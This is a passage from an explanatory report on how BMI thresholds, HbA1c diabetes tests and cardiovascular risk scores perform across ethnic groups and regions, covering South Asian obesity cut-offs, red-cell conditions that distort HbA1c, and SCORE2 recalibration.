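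The London men fit this description. The South Asians had a slightly lower average BMI than the Europeans (25.5 against 25.9) but a higher waist-to-hip ratio. Both groups had the same fasting glucose, 5.4 millimoles per litre, but the South Asians had 38% more insulin in their blood. They were thus using more insulin to keep their glucose normal, years before any of them had diabetes.

Diabetes begins when the pancreas can no longer produce the extra insulin needed to overcome insulin resistance. *Screening and Prognostic Performance of Pre-Pregnancy BMI for Predicting Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* (2026) suggests that ethnic groups also differ in how much spare capacity the pancreas has. If some South Asians have little, they could develop diabetes with only mild insulin resistance. The London measurements cannot test this because they came from fasting blood, which shows resistance better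 than it shows how much insulin the pancreas can make. Someone whose main problem is too little insulin may be thin enough that screening would miss them even with a low BMI threshold.

South Asians also tend to develop diabetes younger. In the English records, the median age at diagnosis was 55 for South Asians and 67 for White people. That gap overstates the difference, because the South Asian participants were on average nine years younger at the start. In the London study, which recruited people of similar ages, the median age at onset was 62 for South Asian men and 67 for European men. Among the few women in the study who developed diabetes, South Asians were no younger than Europeans.

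### Thresholds in force

In 2002, a World Health Organization (WHO) expert consultation concluded that there was too little data to define obesity for Asians. Its report, published in 2004, suggested a BMI of 23 as the point of increased risk and 27.5 as the point of high risk. *Obesity and Dyslipidemia in South Asians* notes that the experts left national limits to each government. Caleyachetty and colleagues point out that the experts relied on body fat measurements from China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, with none from South Asia. Two groups with equal body fat at a given BMI may still differ in risk.

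Britain uses the same two thresholds. In *Identifying and assessing overweight obesity and central adiposity* (2025), NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, sets overweight at a BMI of 23 and obesity at 27.5 for people with South Asian, Chinese, other Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean backgrounds. It also lowers the thresholds for more severe obesity by 2.5. For Arab, Chinese and Black people, 27.5 is within one unit of the equal-risk thresholds from the English study, but for South Asians it is 3.6 units too high. This affects care because access to weight-management services in England depends largely on BMI.

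American doctors have for some years screened Asian patients for diabetes from a BMI of 23. In June 2026 the American Diabetes Association also changed how it diagnoses obesity, in *New Standards of Care in Overweight and Obesity Section*. According to *BMI标准下调，你“被肥胖”了吗* (2026), from the Chinese news service 中国新闻网, Asian people now have obesity at a BMI of 27.5, or between 23 and 27.5 if their waist is at least half their height, or at least 80 centimetres for women or 90 for men. The diagnosis can lead quickly to drug treatment, because the association now wants doctors to offer medicine from the start to patients who have an obesity-related disease or are at high risk of one, according to ADA Meeting News' *Experts share the latest updates on the Standards of Care* (2026).

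In India, guidelines from 2009 set the BMI threshold for overweight at 23 and for obesity at 25, and lowered the thresholds for starting drugs and considering surgery. Misra, Vikram and colleagues (2025) questioned a panel of experts in five rounds, then replaced these categories with two stages in *Revised definition of obesity in Asian Indians living in India*. Stage 1 is a BMI above 23 without any effect on organs or daily life. Stage 2 requires a BMI above 23, a large waist, and either symptoms that limit daily activities or a disease related to obesity.

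A hypothetical woman from Delhi is 1.60 metres tall and weighs 62 kilograms, which gives her a BMI of 24.2. Her waist is 84 centimetres, and she has no symptoms or related disease.

| Guideline | Her category |
|---|---|
| International limits | Healthy weight |
| NICE | Overweight |
| American Diabetes Association, 2026 | Obesity |
| India, 2009 | Overweight |
| India, 2025 | Stage 1 obesity |

*Defining and Diagnosing Obesity in India* reports that most clinicians in India still use the international BMI limits, so her doctor may well tell her that her weight is healthy.

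Waist measurements add information about abdominal fat, but they still need local thresholds. In London, South Asian men with a waist of about 90 centimetres had the same risk of diabetes as European men with a waist of 102 centimetres. The South Asian men were only a few centimetres shorter on average, so height explains little of the difference. NICE nevertheless applies the same waist-to-height limit of 0.5 to every ethnic group.

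### Whether migrants represent people in South Asia

The South Asians in the London study were all first-generation migrants, and nearly two-thirds were Punjabi Sikhs. People who move to England differ from those who stay in South Asia in diet, income and physical activity. The study's thresholds might not suit the participants' grandchildren, let alone people in Chennai or Dhaka.

In *Body Mass Index and Waist Circumference Cut-Points in Multi-Ethnic Populations* (2014), Bodicoat, Gray and colleagues compared 1,346 South Asians in Leicester with 985 people in Jaipur and New Delhi. They had no data on who later developed diabetes, so they found the BMI at which each group had the same average fasting glucose as White people in Leicester with a BMI of 30. It was 24.9 for South Asians in Leicester and 18.2 for people in India.

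A BMI of 18.2 is underweight, so no health service could use it as a threshold for obesity. The equivalent waist for Indian women was 53.5 centimetres, with a confidence interval that began at 12.7. These results suggest that the method is unreliable when glucose rises only slowly with weight. If fasting glucose rises by 0.03 millimoles per litre for each unit of BMI, and one laboratory's results run 0.1 higher than another's, the threshold moves by more than three units. The three laboratories in the study used different glucose tests, and British quality-control data show an average difference of 0.3 between such methods. Bodicoat and colleagues checked that the Indian threshold would stay below 30 despite a difference of this size, but the figure of 18.2 is still unreliable.

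Larger surveys in Asia suggest a BMI threshold in the low twenties. Misra and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian household surveys, one of them covering 770,000 adults, in which diabetes became more common as BMI rose above 21.8. 2 Minute Medicine summarizes surveys from low- and middle-income countries that suggest screening men in east, south and south-east Asia from a BMI of 23.8. That is almost the same as the English figure for South Asians, but the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated people with diabetes from people without it. They did not compare risk with that of White people at a BMI of 30. The surveys support testing for diabetes at a BMI well below 30 in India, but they cannot confirm the exact BMI at which the risks are equal.

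### Diabetes risk and the risk of death

Groups with the same risk of diabetes can have different risks of dying. The best evidence from India is *Body-mass index, blood pressure, and cause-specific mortality in India* (Gajalakshmi, Lacey and colleagues, 2018), for which researchers recruited 500,810 adults in Chennai between 1998 and 2001 and recorded deaths until 2015. The main analysis covered 414,746 people aged 35 to 69 without serious chronic disease at the start, 29,519 of whom died before age 70.

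Blood pressure was about 1 mmHg higher for each additional unit of BMI, and 8% of people with a BMI of 30 or more reported having diabetes, compared with 2% of those below 18.5. Although high blood pressure and diabetes both raise the risk of death, BMI had little relation to deaths from heart disease or stroke, and the overall death rate fell as BMI rose from 15 to 30. But in studies mostly of people of European origin, the risk of death was lowest at a BMI of 20 to 25 and about 50% higher at 30 to 35.

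Poverty and illness could explain part of this result. Thin people in Chennai were poorer, less educated and, among men, more likely to smoke. The researchers adjusted for these differences, left out the first two years of follow-up, and found the same pattern in people who had never smoked. However, adjusting for housing and schooling cannot fully account for hunger or infection in childhood. Gajalakshmi and colleagues suggest that if early hardship both keeps people thin and damages their health, gaining weight as an adult could be about as harmful in South Asia as elsewhere.

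The study weakens the case for lowering every BMI threshold on the grounds that South Asians have more body fat, but it does not show that obesity is safe for Indians. A BMI of 24 is a good reason to test an Indian patient's glucose, but it is poor evidence that the patient's weight will shorten their life. It is also a poor guide to South Asians' risk of heart disease, which doctors need other measurements to estimate.

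### Labelling most adults

Small changes in the threshold affect large numbers of people. *Burden of Obesity in India* (2026) cites an estimate that 254 million Indians had a BMI of 25 or more in 2021. Using the international obesity threshold of 30, only 9.8% of women and 5.4% of men had obesity in 2022. A threshold of 23 would classify most adults in many cities as having obesity. Even around 2000, 54% of the people in the Chennai analysis had a BMI of at least 22.5, and 79% of the South Asian men in London had a BMI of 23 or more.

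Most people just above an equal-risk threshold will not develop diabetes soon. At the English rate of 10 cases per 1,000 person-years, about 90% would still be free of it after ten years. Research published in *Nature* in November 2026 suggests that excess fat alone often does not lead to organ damage either. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the researchers used data on more than 840,000 adults in China, Britain, the United States and Spain to test a definition that separates people whose fat has already harmed their organs from people whose fat has not. In the three groups followed for more than ten years, 77% to 91% of the people without organ damage did not develop it.

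Those people still had a 19% higher risk of death than people with neither obesity nor organ damage, while people whose organs were affected had a 69% higher risk. None of the four groups was in South Asia, so the percentages may differ there. The Indian definition makes a similar distinction but calls both stages obesity.

Tillin and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for preventing diabetes but warn against using them to label people obese, because the effect of that label is unknown. Bodicoat and colleagues worry that a very low threshold would overwhelm clinics and discourage patients who could never get below it. Pam Brown, writing for British doctors in *Diabetes Distilled*, expects the thresholds for Bangladeshi people to have a significant impact on services, but thinks that knowing their risk could motivate some patients to change their habits.

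The right threshold therefore depends on what it is used to decide. A glucose test is cheap and has few risks, so a health service can reasonably offer one from a BMI of 23. Drugs and surgery need stronger evidence that patients benefit at that BMI. There is some evidence for lifestyle programmes. A trial in India found that they prevented or delayed diabetes, but the participants already had raised glucose and the researchers had not chosen them by BMI alone.

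### Diabetes risk questionnaires

Many health services ask people to fill in a questionnaire, then offer a blood test to those with high scores. British guidance recommends this approach, according to Diabetes on the Net. The questionnaires combine BMI or waist circumference with factors such as age and family history, so they can identify some thin people at high risk.

A questionnaire can still contain thresholds from the population it was developed for. FINDRISC, from Finland, gives no points for a BMI below 25 or for a man's waist below 94 centimetres. The Indian Diabetes Risk Score uses age, waist, physical activity and family history but not BMI, and it gives points for a man's waist from 90 centimetres. A man in Delhi with a BMI of 24 and a waist of 92 centimetres would get no points for either measurement on FINDRISC, but he would get points for his waist on the Indian score.

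Some evidence supports using waist measurements instead of BMI. *Evidence of ethnic variations in the relationships between routinely recorded clinical factors and T2D* (2025) reviewed seven studies of how well body measurements identify people with type 2 diabetes, and found that measures of abdominal fat did so better than BMI across ethnic groups. The evidence was of low to moderate quality, partly because many of the studies measured weight and diabetes at the same time.

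A clinic can allow for Indians' lower scores on the Finnish questionnaire by offering the blood test at a lower score, so lower scores alone do not make the questionnaire worse for them. A lower cutoff would not be enough if the questionnaire ranks thin people with large waists below heavier people at less risk. To find out, a clinic would have to give both questionnaires to local people and test everyone's glucose, including those with low scores.

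## HbA1c where red blood cells differ

People who score high on a diabetes questionnaire usually have their HbA1c measured next. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 48 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol) or above, which is 6.5% in the older units, and British doctors call 42 to 47 mmol/mol prediabetes. The patient does not have to fast, and one sample reflects about three months of blood glucose. The World Health Organization accepted the test for diagnosis in 2011.

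### How the age of red cells affects the result

Glucose attaches to haemoglobin slowly and mostly stays there. A new red cell has little of it, and a cell near the end of its life of about 120 days has the most. A blood sample contains cells of every age, so the result depends roughly on two things:

$$\text{HbA1c} \approx k \times \text{average glucose} \times \text{average age of the red cells}$$

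Here $k$ is a constant. If red cells die early, those in the sample are younger on average, and HbA1c is lower at the same glucose. *HbA1c reconsidered* cites measurements in people without diabetes, whose average red cell age ranged from 38 to 60 days. By the formula, HbA1c would be 58% higher at 60 days than at 38 with the same blood glucose.

If a man's red cells have an average age of 44 days instead of 50, glucose that would otherwise produce an HbA1c of 52 mmol/mol produces about 46 (52 × 44/50). His glucose is high enough for diabetes, but his result is below the diabetes threshold of 48, so his doctor would tell him he has prediabetes. A second HbA1c test would probably give the same answer.

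The laboratory's result of 46 is the correct share of his haemoglobin with glucose attached. In other patients, the assay measures that share wrongly. A better assay can correct their results but not his. The table applies the average errors from the studies below to a man whose true level is 52.

| Condition | Cause of the error | Average error, mmol/mol | His result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G6PD deficiency | Red cells die early | −10 | 42 |
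| *PIEZO1* variant, common in South Asians | Altered red cells | −2 | 50 |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia | Red cells are older | +7 | 59 |
| Sickle cell trait, with one assay in Ghana | Assay | −9 | 43 |

### G6PD deficiency

The enzyme G6PD protects red cells from chemical damage. In people with too little of it, the cells break down early, usually without symptoms. The deficiency protects against severe malaria and affects more than 400 million people, mostly with ancestry in Africa, Asia, the Middle East or the Mediterranean. The gene is on the X chromosome, so a man needs only one faulty copy to have the deficiency. Women with only one faulty copy usually have a smaller HbA1c error than men with the deficiency.

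The main British evidence comes from Martin, Samuel and colleagues at Exeter and Queen Mary University of London. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent* (2025), they checked 467,368 people from UK Biobank and 43,011 from Genes & Health, a study of British Bangladeshis and Pakistanis, for two genetic variants that cause the deficiency. About 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men had one of the variants, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men. Fewer than 1 in 50 of the men with a variant had a diagnosis of the deficiency in their records. On average, men with a variant had an HbA1c 10 mmol/mol lower than other men, but almost the same glucose.

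Among men diagnosed with type 2 diabetes since 2011, those with a variant were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7). Men with diabetes and a variant also had 37% higher odds (interval 1% to 86%) of small-vessel complications, mainly eye disease. Both results are imprecise, and the age difference comes from only nine Black men with a variant, 19 men in Genes & Health and fewer than five Asian men in UK Biobank. It also leaves out men with undiagnosed diabetes, so the real delay could be longer.

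Counting the cases HbA1c misses requires a comparison with a test that does not depend on red cells. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* (Bentley, Ntabadde and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the oral glucose tolerance test, which measures blood glucose after a fast and again two hours after a sugary drink. The participants were African immigrants around Washington, DC, none with known diabetes. Of the 54 people with G6PD deficiency, 17 had prediabetes or diabetes by the glucose test. HbA1c identified none of these 17 at the American prediabetes cut-off of 5.7%, although four of them had diabetes. The deficient group had twice the usual share of newly made red cells, which fits a shorter cell life.

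With only 17 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 20%. But G6PD deficiency is not the main reason HbA1c performed badly in this study. HbA1c also missed half of the 195 cases in people with normal enzyme activity, so leaving out everyone with the deficiency raises the detection rate only from 46% to 50%. Bentley and colleagues cite a review of studies in seven African countries in which HbA1c found 57% of diabetes cases, so the problem is not limited to immigrants. Some disagreement between the tests is expected, since HbA1c measures long-term average blood sugar and the glucose tolerance test measures how the body handles a single dose of sugar.

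### A variant common in South Asians

In 2024 Queen Mary University of London announced that 7.6% of people of South Asian heritage carry a gene variant that lowers HbA1c. People with one copy received a diabetes diagnosis about a year later than people without the variant, and people with two copies received it two years later. The university took 7.6% of the 420,000 South Asians with diabetes in England to estimate that HbA1c is too low in about 32,000 of them. This estimate counts people with low readings, not missed diagnoses.

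The variant is in *PIEZO1*, a gene that affects red cells. *Genetic architecture of routinely acquired blood tests* (Jacobs, Stow and colleagues, 2024) reports an average HbA1c of 40.8 in Genes & Health participants without the variant, 38.2 in those with one copy and 34.0 in those with two. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in blood sugar, because carriers also had slightly lower glucose and slightly less diabetes. At the same fasting glucose, carriers' HbA1c was still 2.3 lower. The researchers found no significant difference in the quarter of participants with the highest random glucose, so the error may be smaller in the people most likely to be diagnosed.

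Jacobs and colleagues estimated that carriers were diagnosed 1.6 years later, which could mean either that the variant hides their diabetes or that they have less of it. *Rethinking HbA1c* (Babb de Villiers, 2026), a preprint on more than 63,000 people, supports the first explanation. Carriers had the same fasting glucose as others and fewer diagnoses of diabetes, but more eye disease once diagnosed. The researchers estimated that over ten years the variant leads to 303 missed diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and 1,019 of prediabetes per 100,000 adults.

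### Iron deficiency

Iron deficiency usually raises HbA1c. The body makes fewer new red cells, so the average cell is older and has had longer to collect glucose. *Interference of iron deficiency in glycated hemoglobin testing and its clinical implications* (Souza and Domingueti, 2026) combined 30 studies and found that HbA1c was 7.2 mmol/mol higher in people with iron-deficiency anaemia (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 10.9). In 14 studies of iron treatment, HbA1c fell by 5.5 mmol/mol. A person with a true level of 42 mmol/mol could therefore be diagnosed with diabetes if a poor diet or heavy periods had caused iron-deficiency anaemia.

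The evidence on iron deficiency is less consistent than that on G6PD deficiency. Another review, *Iron Deficiency, Iron Deficiency Anemia, and HbA1c Levels in Nondiabetic Adults*, found nine studies of iron treatment, three of which reported a rise in HbA1c afterward. In one of those three, the written conclusion contradicted the study's own data. A fall after treatment is also weaker evidence than it seems that the earlier result was too high, because iron prompts the marrow to release many young red cells, which temporarily lowers HbA1c even if the earlier result was right.

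### Errors in the assay

A study from Accra found a large error caused by the assay. People with sickle cell trait have one copy of the sickle gene and are usually well. About 30% of Ghanaians have the trait, according to *Common diabetes test could miss the condition* (2026), a release from ADLM, an association of laboratory specialists. Researchers at Korle Bu Teaching Hospital used two methods to test blood from 198 people with the trait: high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the different forms of haemoglobin, and an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect haemoglobin with glucose attached.

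| 198 people with sickle cell trait | HPLC | Immunoassay |
|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| In the prediabetes range | 68 | 22 |
| In the diabetes range | 8 | 0 |

Both methods tested the same blood, so the age of the red cells cannot explain the difference. The two methods nearly agreed in people with normal haemoglobin. The researchers compared the methods with each other and not with glucose, so the study does not prove that the HPLC results were right.

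The finding also conflicts with a systematic review, *Glycated Haemoglobin Versus Serum Fructosamine in Assessing Glycaemic Control*, which concludes that certified immunoassays are generally reliable in people with sickle cell trait. Manufacturers use different antibodies, so the problem in Accra may not affect other immunoassays. HPLC is not always the better choice either, since the review warns that some HPLC machines give results that are too low in people with haemoglobin E, a variant common in Asia.

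Haemoglobin E had the opposite effect in British Bangladeshis and Pakistanis. Babb de Villiers describes a second preprint, covering 43,088 people, in which carriers had higher HbA1c than non-carriers at the same glucose level and more diagnoses of diabetes, but less diabetic eye disease. The researchers suspect that doctors were diagnosing and treating some people who did not have diabetes. A laboratory therefore needs to know which haemoglobin variants are common locally and how they affect its own machine's readings.

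### What a model learns from HbA1c

These errors can enter risk scores and trained models in two ways, and the first is through the patient's own result. QDiabetes, a British score, estimates the chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. One version uses only characteristics such as weight, smoking and family history, and another adds HbA1c. Martin and colleagues entered two imaginary 40-year-old Black men with identical characteristics, and the version without HbA1c gave both a risk of 48.6%. They then gave each man a typical HbA1c for men who later developed diabetes, which was 44.6 without a G6PD variant and 37.9 with one. The version with HbA1c put their risks at 71% and 30% respectively. Adding the blood test should have improved the estimate, but it made the score understate the risk for the man with the variant.

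The second way is through the training labels, which record which patients had diabetes. In many countries those diagnoses depend on HbA1c. The results from Bentley and colleagues show what a model could learn from such labels.

| | G6PD deficiency | Normal enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 467 |
| Abnormal by glucose tolerance test | 17 (31%) | 195 (42%) |
| Abnormal by HbA1c | 0 | 153 (33%) |
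| Abnormal by both | 0 | 98 |

If a model trained on the HbA1c labels could recognize people with G6PD deficiency, for example from their high share of new red cells, it would learn that they are never abnormal. Otherwise, it would underestimate the risk of everyone who resembled them.

Validation against the same HbA1c labels would not reveal the problem, because a model that simply copied HbA1c would have 100% sensitivity and specificity. A model that perfectly reproduced the glucose tolerance results would score lower. It would identify 98 of the 153 cases defined by HbA1c (64% sensitivity) and rule out 254 of the other 368 people (69% specificity).

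Recalibration would not help either, because it matches predictions to local event rates, and those rates would come from the same test. Retraining on local patients could even make the model reproduce the error more closely. Developers can detect the problem only if some patients in the validation study have had their glucose measured.

### The dispute in India

In February 2026 Samajdar, Joshi, Misra and Vikram published a review in *The Lancet Regional Health – Southeast Asia* that questioned the use of HbA1c alone in India. According to Fortis Healthcare's *Standard Diabetes Test May Mislead Diagnosis and Monitoring in South Asian Populations* (2026), they advise clinics with few resources to diagnose diabetes with the glucose tolerance test and large hospitals to combine that test with HbA1c. Misra also led the work on the new Indian definition of obesity.

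According to South First's *Why your diabetes diagnosis might be wrong* (2026), the review cites surveys in which 57% of Indian women and about 25% of men had anaemia, and estimates that about 8.5% of the population has G6PD deficiency. These conditions tend to push HbA1c in opposite directions, so it could be about right on average across India but wrong for many individuals. In one study of young adults, 23.3% were in the prediabetes range by HbA1c, but only 7.8% were by the glucose tolerance test. In another study, from South India, the glucose test found about twice as much prediabetes as HbA1c did. The review's warning that diagnosis could come four years late is based on the small number of British men studied by Martin and colleagues.

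According to South First's *India's go-to diabetes test under scrutiny* (2026), a researcher at India's National Institute of Epidemiology defended HbA1c, arguing that only severe anaemia makes the test unreliable and that fewer than 2% of adults under 70 have it. Another argument for HbA1c is that fasting tests require extra visits, which cost daily wage workers income. The reviewers answered that even mild iron deficiency can raise HbA1c.

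The other reply, *A call for national standardization and cut-off validation* (Chakraborty, 2026), points out that glucose tests also have faults. Between 15% and 25% of people get a different classification when they repeat a glucose tolerance test. A person's fasting glucose varies more from day to day than their HbA1c does, and a sample left at room temperature loses 5% to 7% of its glucose each hour. Chakraborty recommends certified HbA1c methods that can detect haemoglobin variants, with cut-offs validated in India.

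These are good reasons to keep HbA1c as the usual first test. Certification is clearly needed, as only 70% of the HbA1c assays in a survey of 310 Indian laboratories were certified. But it would not help the man whose red cells die early, because his HbA1c is very repeatable but always too low. A lower national cut-off would not solve this either, because one low enough to detect his diabetes would wrongly diagnose diabetes in many people who have iron deficiency.

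### Choosing another test

A glucose test avoids all these red-cell errors, even when their cause is unknown. Fasting glucose is the simplest option, and *Prevalence of diabetes and pre-diabetes in rural Tehri Garhwal, India* notes that HbA1c is relatively expensive and hard to get in some poorer countries. But fasting glucose misses many early cases. In the Washington study, it was abnormal in only 36% of the people with an abnormal glucose tolerance test. The tolerance test detects the rest, but it requires two blood samples and a two-hour wait.

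Continuous monitors worn on the skin record glucose day and night. The Indian review recommends them for following patients in large hospitals, not for diagnosis. For patients elsewhere, it suggests finger-prick tests at home, which are much cheaper.

Doctors could keep HbA1c as the first test and measure glucose when the result does not fit the patient. *Glycemic assessment when hemoglobin A1c is unreliable* (Wu, Guan and Cai, 2026) proposes a framework for such cases. But a low HbA1c seldom looks suspicious, so doctors may never order the glucose test. A high risk score before the HbA1c test could prompt them to. The imaginary man with a 48.6% risk and an HbA1c of 37.9 would be a good candidate for a glucose test.

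Testing for G6PD deficiency would find some of these patients in advance, although it would not detect the *PIEZO1* variant. Each person needs the test only once, and the World Health Organization already recommends it where more than 5% of people have the deficiency. Bentley and colleagues prefer measuring the enzyme to testing the gene, because a gene test cannot show how much enzyme a woman with one faulty copy has. The gene test may be better where malaria is common. In trials of malaria patients in six African countries, 10% of men with the deficient gene had normal enzyme results, probably because the infection had destroyed their older red cells.

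Doctors who know that a patient has G6PD deficiency could correct the HbA1c result. When Bentley and colleagues added 0.9 percentage points, the test found 12 of the 17 cases instead of none. But they had calculated the correction from the same people, and one number may not suit everyone. In Sardinian children with type 1 diabetes, *Quantifying the effect of glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on glycated hemoglobin values* found a reduction of 1.3 points. The formula predicts a larger error for people with higher glucose, because a shorter cell life lowers HbA1c by a proportion rather than a fixed amount.

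Correcting HbA1c by race would be worse. *Interpreting A1C*, from the American diabetes institute NIDDK, reports that HbA1c may be 0.25 to 1.0 points higher in African Americans than in White Americans, and that differences in glucose do not necessarily explain the gap. A correction based on the average gap would lower every Black patient's result, including results that are already too low in men with G6PD deficiency.

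## Cardiovascular risk calculators outside their home regions

Doctors prescribe statins and blood pressure drugs to many people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. To decide who should take these drugs, they estimate each person's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death over the next ten years. For people aged 50 to 69, European guidelines class a risk of at least 5% as high and at least 10% as very high. For people under 50, the thresholds are 2.5% and 7.5%.

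### Predictor weights and the baseline

A risk score has two parts. Its weights describe how much each characteristic, such as smoking, raises or lowers a person's risk compared with a reference person. Its baseline is the reference person's own ten-year risk. If the baseline risk is $R_0$ and a person's weighted characteristics add up to $w$, that person's risk is

$$1-(1-R_0)^{e^{w}}$$

SCORE2, the risk score that European guidelines recommend, uses as its reference man a 60-year-old non-smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg, total cholesterol of 6 millimoles per litre, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 1.3 and a baseline risk of 3.95%. For a 50-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 and the same HDL, age lowers the risk relative to the reference man, but smoking and higher blood pressure raise it. His weights add up to 0.23, and $e^{0.23}$ is 1.26,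 so his risk is $1 - 0.9605^{1.26}$, or 5.0%. With the same weights and a baseline risk of 10%, his risk would be 12.4%.

The weights that risk calculators give to each risk factor seem to differ little between regions. Hageman, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region*, refitted SCORE2 to several Asian cohorts and got weights very similar to the European ones. The baseline risk varies much more because it includes the effects of everything the score leaves out, such as diet, poverty and the quality of medical care. A score with the wrong baseline will overestimate or underestimate nearly everyone's risk. According to *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models*, rates of cardiovascular disease in Eastern Europe can be two to four times those in Western Europe.

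### From Framingham to PREVENT

The first widely used scores came from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. A later version, in the American cholesterol guidelines of 2001, predicted coronary heart disease but not stroke. In 2013 American heart organizations introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict both. According to *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years*, researchers developed them from data on five groups of Black and White Americans, with a separate equation for each combination of race and sex.

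*Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* reports that the American equations overestimated men's risk by 43% in one cohort and 63% in the other. Adjusting the equations to each cohort's event rate changed these errors to a 3% underestimate in the first and an 11% overestimate in the second. In a Chinese cohort, the equations for White Americans overestimated men's five-year risk by 63% and underestimated women's by 34%, so applying the same correction to both sexes would have made one of the errors worse.

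In 2019 the World Health Organization published risk charts for 21 regions. *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* reports that the researchers derived the weight of each risk factor from data on 376,177 people, then adjusted the risks to each region's disease rates. One version needs no blood test because it uses body mass index in place of cholesterol and diabetes.

Europe's original SCORE predicted only deaths and used data from people recruited before 1986. Several countries, including Greece, Iceland and Switzerland, made their own adjusted versions, according to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*. SCORE2 replaced SCORE in 2021 and also predicts non-fatal heart attacks and strokes. The American Heart Association's newest equations, PREVENT, add heart failure. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary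 Prevention* notes that they cover ages 30 to 79 and are based on data from more than six million people.

### Recalibrating SCORE2 to a region

Researchers calculated SCORE2's weights from data on 677,684 people in 45 cohorts, then adapted the score to Europe by recalibrating its predictions in four steps (*SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, 2021).

1. **Group the countries.** The researchers used cardiovascular death rates reported by the World Health Organization, adjusted for age and sex. Countries with fewer than 100 deaths per 100,000 people are low-risk, those with 100 to 149 moderate-risk, those with 150 to 299 high-risk, and those with 300 or more very-high-risk. Britain and France are in the low-risk group, while Russia, Romania and Egypt are in the very-high-risk group.
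2. **Estimate how many people have an event.** Death records leave out people who survive a heart attack or stroke. The researchers therefore multiplied the deaths in each age group and sex by the number of events per death, which they had estimated from records of 10.8 million people. If 50 of 10,000 men die over ten years and there are four events for each death, the estimated ten-year risk is 2%.
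3. **Fit two constants.** For each age group, they calculated the risk that the original model gives someone with the region's average blood pressure, cholesterol and other characteristics. They compared it with the risk estimated in step 2 and, on a transformed scale, fitted a straight line through the age groups. The line's intercept is $a$ and its slope is $b$.
4. **Transform each person's risk.** If the original model gives a risk of $p$, the recalibrated risk is

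$$p_{\text{region}} = 1-\exp\!\left(-e^{a}\,[-\ln(1-p)]^{\,b}\right)$$

For the 50-year-old smoker, $p$ is 5.0% and $-\ln(1-p)$ is 0.0508. In a low-risk country, $e^{a}$ is 0.566 and $0.0508^{b}$ is 0.108. Their product is 0.061, so his risk is 5.9%. In a very-high-risk country, the corresponding values are 1.792 and 0.0845. Their product is 0.151, so his risk is 14.0%. The table gives the constants for men, as in the software function *11 SCORE2 func*.

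| Region | $a$ | $b$ | His ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5699 | 0.7476 | 5.9% |
| Moderate | −0.1565 | 0.8009 | 7.6% |
| High | 0.3207 | 0.9360 | 8.1% |
| Very high | 0.5836 | 0.8294 | 14.0% |

By European limits he is at high risk in France and very high risk in Russia.

The jump from 8.1% to 14.0% is a weakness of using four groups. This man's estimated risk would be 73% higher in a country with 301 deaths per 100,000 than in one with 299. A small error in counting deaths could put a country near a cutoff in the wrong group.

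SCORE2's developers tested how well it ranks people by risk in 25 cohorts not used to build it, with 1.13 million people in 15 countries. The C-index, a version of the C-statistic for events over time, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 and was lowest in Lithuania and Russia. They tested calibration against individual records only in Britain, because they thought the other cohorts did not reflect current national rates. They also compared predicted rates with national registries in five countries, none of them in SCORE2's high-risk or very-high-risk regions.

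### The Asia-Pacific version

Hageman and colleagues repeated the procedure for Asia and Oceania, keeping the European weights. They used data on 8.4 million people in Singapore, South Korea, China, Brunei and Thailand to estimate the number of events per death, and used the European multipliers to steady the pattern across ages. The cutoffs between the four regions are the same as in Europe, but the 50-year-old smoker has a higher risk in every region.

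| Region | SCORE2, Europe | SCORE2 Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.9% | 10% |
| Moderate | 7.6% | 12% |
| High | 8.1% | 16% |
| Very high | 14.0% | 22% |

Two regions with the same death rate can differ in this way if one has more non-fatal events per death. Average characteristics also matter. If people in one region have lower cholesterol but just as many heart attacks, recalibration gives a higher risk there for the same cholesterol level. An Asian health service therefore cannot choose a European version of SCORE2 by looking up its own death rate.

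The validation covered 9.56 million people in 13 studies from 12 countries, 350,550 of whom had an event. The pooled C-index was 0.710, about the same as for the WHO charts. In individual cohorts it ranged from 0.605 (confidence interval 0.597 to 0.613) to 0.840 (0.771 to 0.909). The interval for the lowest figure is narrow, so chance cannot explain why the score ranked people poorly in that cohort. The highest figure is much less certain.

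Hageman and colleagues checked calibration in four countries. Predictions matched the observed rates well in Thailand and Singapore but were too high in South Korea and Brunei. Three of the four datasets had also been used to set the number of events per death, which should have made a good match easier. The Brunei result is hard to interpret because many measurements were missing and follow-up lasted only seven years. The South Korean result is more worrying because an earlier study had already found that the European version overestimated risk there, and the Asia-Pacific version generally gives higher risks. Recalibration to a regional average may therefore have made the predictions less accurate there.

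### When nearly everyone is at high risk

A treatment threshold from one region can be hard to use in another, even when the risk estimates are accurate. In simulated populations, Hageman and colleagues found that 38% of men aged 40 to 69 in the low-risk Asia-Pacific region had a risk above 10%, compared with 92% in the very-high-risk region. A health service in the very-high-risk region that treated everyone above 10% would have to treat almost every man in that age range.

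In *Validation of SCORE2 on a sample from the Russian population*, Svinin, Kutsenko and colleagues (2024) found that the European risk limits put 63% of the men in their study at very high risk and only 2% at low-to-moderate risk. They proposed higher limits for men, which would put 20% at very high risk and 18% at low-to-moderate risk.

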